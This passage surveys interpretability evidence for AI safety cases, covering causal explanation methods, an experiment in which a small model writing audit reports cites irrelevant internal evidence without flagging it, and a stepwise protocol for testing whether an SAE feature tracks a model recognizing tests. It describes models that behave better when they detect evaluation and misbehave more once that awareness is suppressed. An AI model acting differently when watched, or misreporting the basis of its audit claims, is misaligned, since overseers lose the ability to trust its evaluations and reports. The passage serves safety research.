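In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) asked what existing safety standards require. They derived 19 criteria from four publications on the safety of vehicles and machine learning, then scored six explanation methods on each. A method got 2 points if its type of output contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it does so partly, and 0 if it cannot.

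For example, one standard describes a chain of cause and effect that leads from a triggering condition to an error. SHAP produces a ranked list of features, and however accurate that list is, it contains no chain. A structural causal model, which is a diagram of causes and effects with equations for each arrow, does contain one. Identifying hazards involves four criteria, for a maximum of 8 points. The structural causal model scored 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of

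(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

Causal methods also had a clear advantage in managing training data and investigating incidents, but not in the other four stages of a system's life, which include monitoring the system while it runs. A safety case therefore doesn't need causal evidence for every purpose.

The scoring depends on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues took "causal" to mean what would happen under an intervention, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also stress that the right kind of output can still be wrong. For example, in their own test on 1,996 real driving clips, the fitted causal model linked only three of seven kinds of image disturbance, such as darkness and noise, to changes in the car's planned path, but a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed effects for all seven.

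The same check is useful for language models. A steering experiment is the right kind of evidence for a claim about what a feature does to the output, but reviewers still have to examine its quality. They can reject a list of top-activating texts for this purpose without assessing its quality, because it is the wrong kind of evidence.

### What auditors do with internal evidence

Readers can misuse even good evidence. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write 600 audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, and varied the amount and kind of evidence the model got. For some reports it had notes about the passage, and for others it had internal evidence from a second model that had processed the passage, such as the labels of active SAE features. As a control, the report-writing model sometimes got internal evidence for a different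 passage. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Claims tied to the text | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports worse. Adding it to the notes made the reports slightly more useful but also increased misuse, and the combination contained far more material than the notes alone. The control results are more worrying, because reports given internal evidence from the wrong passage cited about as many pieces of evidence (9.65 on average) as reports given evidence from the right one (10.13). Of the 60 control reports, 39 were largely correct about the policy while seriously misusing the irrelevant evidence, and only 3 of those 39 warned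 that the evidence was weak.

The auditor could get the policy right by reading the passage. Someone auditing a model for a hidden tendency has no such text, so irrelevant internal evidence might mislead them more. Human experts and stronger models may also be more careful than the 7-billion-parameter model in this experiment. Anyone who relies on an auditor can test how careful it is by occasionally supplying shuffled evidence and checking whether the auditor notices.

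### How much should a safety case demand?

Lin and Liu, along with Joshi and colleagues, would make causal identification central. Evidence should rule out other explanations of the same result, or the safety case should list those that remain. This guards against relying on a mechanism that looks right on the tested prompts but fails elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. But the required assumptions are often impossible to verify in a large model, and a strict rule could exclude a tool that regularly finds real problems just because nobody can fully explain why it works.

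In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers should be more pragmatic, choosing tasks on which success would bring them closer to an important goal, such as catching a deceptive model, and judging a method by how well it does on those tasks. In the Sonnet 4.5 result, for example, researchers suppressed a few features and found behaviour that ordinary tests had missed, without having to explain how the whole model works.

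Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a substitute task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there but fail on the real goal. A probe that detects planted lies only because they are all about money would do well on the substitute task but miss lies about anything else. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but also objects that its proponents do not explain how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking the goal.

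This disagreement matters less for finding problems than for showing that they are absent. If a poorly understood tool leads an auditor to insecure code, the auditor can confirm the problem by checking the code, without a theory of how the tool works. When the tool finds nothing, the auditor has nothing to check, so the developer needs a measured detection rate on planted problems, as proponents of the pragmatic view suggest, and a reason to think that real problems would leave similar traces in the network, as the causal critics ask.

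A more cautious option is to use interpretability only alongside behavioural evidence. Lee, Liu and colleagues see it as a way to deepen and extend benchmarks, and Yoo's experiment suggests that internal evidence is most useful when something else supports the report. But behavioural evidence is weakest when a model recognizes tests, which is also when internal evidence could add the most. A rule that behaviour always takes priority would have left Sonnet 4.5's score of zero unchallenged. It makes more sense to require that internal evidence predict behaviour that researchers can then observe, as it did in the suppression experiment.

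### From a feature to a piece of evidence

Suppose a researcher reads the texts that most activate an SAE feature, sees many artificial-looking scenarios, and claims that the feature shows the model knows it is being tested. The table lists the steps needed to turn that claim into evidence for a safety case.

| Step | Test | Control | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the response | Measure the feature on new tests and real conversations from several sources | Random features that are active equally often | It separates tests from conversations no better than the controls |
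| 2. Isolate the cue | Vary signs of a test and opportunities for harm separately | Change irrelevant details of the same texts | The feature follows the opportunity for harm |
| 3. Check the use | Subtract the feature's direction during tests | Equally large edits in 20 other directions, and the same edit in scenarios with no sign of a test | Misbehaviour rises as much under the controls |
| 4. Look for backups | After the edit, use a probe and the model's written reasoning to look for remaining awareness | Unedited runs in which the model is told that it is being tested | The probe detects awareness as well as before, so the edit did not remove it |
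| 5. Calibrate | Repeat the edit on a copy trained to misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test | A copy given similar training without the planted behaviour | The edit does not reveal the planted behaviour, or it causes as much misbehaviour in the control copy |

The second step is easy to overlook because misalignment tests usually give the model a chance to do harm, while most ordinary conversations do not. Suppose the feature's average activations are as follows.

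| | No opportunity for harm | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Test | 0.4 | 3.1 |

The full table shows that signs of a test add only 0.2, whereas an opportunity for harm adds 2.7. "Opportunity to do harm" would therefore be a better label for the feature, and the original claim would fail at this point. A researcher who compares only harmless conversations (0.2) with tempting tests (3.1) will wrongly think that the feature detects tests.

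If the feature responds to signs of a test, the third step is to test whether the model's behaviour depends on it. Misbehaviour may rise from 0 to 8 percent, as in the Sonnet 4.5 result, for two different reasons. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| Explanation | Tests with obvious signs | Similar scenarios without signs | Difference between the rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the test had prevented misbehaviour | 0% to 8% | 8% to 8% | 8 points |
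| The edit makes the model less careful everywhere | 0% to 8% | 0% to 8% | 0 points |

Only the first pattern supports the claim. If the chosen direction were no different from the 20 control directions, it would still have the largest effect of the 21 about 5 percent of the time. The researcher must choose the feature and the size of the edit before seeing these results, because someone who tries hundreds of features will find one that beats 20 random directions.

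If the fourth step fails, the edited model may still recognize the test through other features, so its rate of misbehaviour in situations it treats as real could be higher than 8 percent. The failure doesn't refute the claim that this feature matters. The researcher could suppress the other features too and repeat the third step. The fifth step checks the whole procedure on a case where the answer is known. If that check fails, a clean result on the real model is weak evidence.

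A claim that passes causal testing could enter the safety case as: "In 500 tests of this kind, subtracting the feature raised misbehaviour from 0 to 8 percent, while none of 20 control edits raised it above 1 percent. The edit had no such effect in scenarios without signs of a test. Results from the original tests may therefore understate misbehaviour in real use." This wording drops the word "knows" because the experiments measured only how edits changed the model's behaviour.

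This evidence weakens the developer's claim that the model is safe, so an honest safety case should include it. The developer could respond by using the higher rate in its risk estimate, or by building tests that the model does not recognize as tests. It could not cite the feature's inactivity in a later test as proof that the model had not detected the test, because the fourth step allows for the model to detect a test without this feature. The developer would also have to repeat the experiments after further training, which can change both what activates the feature and what depends on it.
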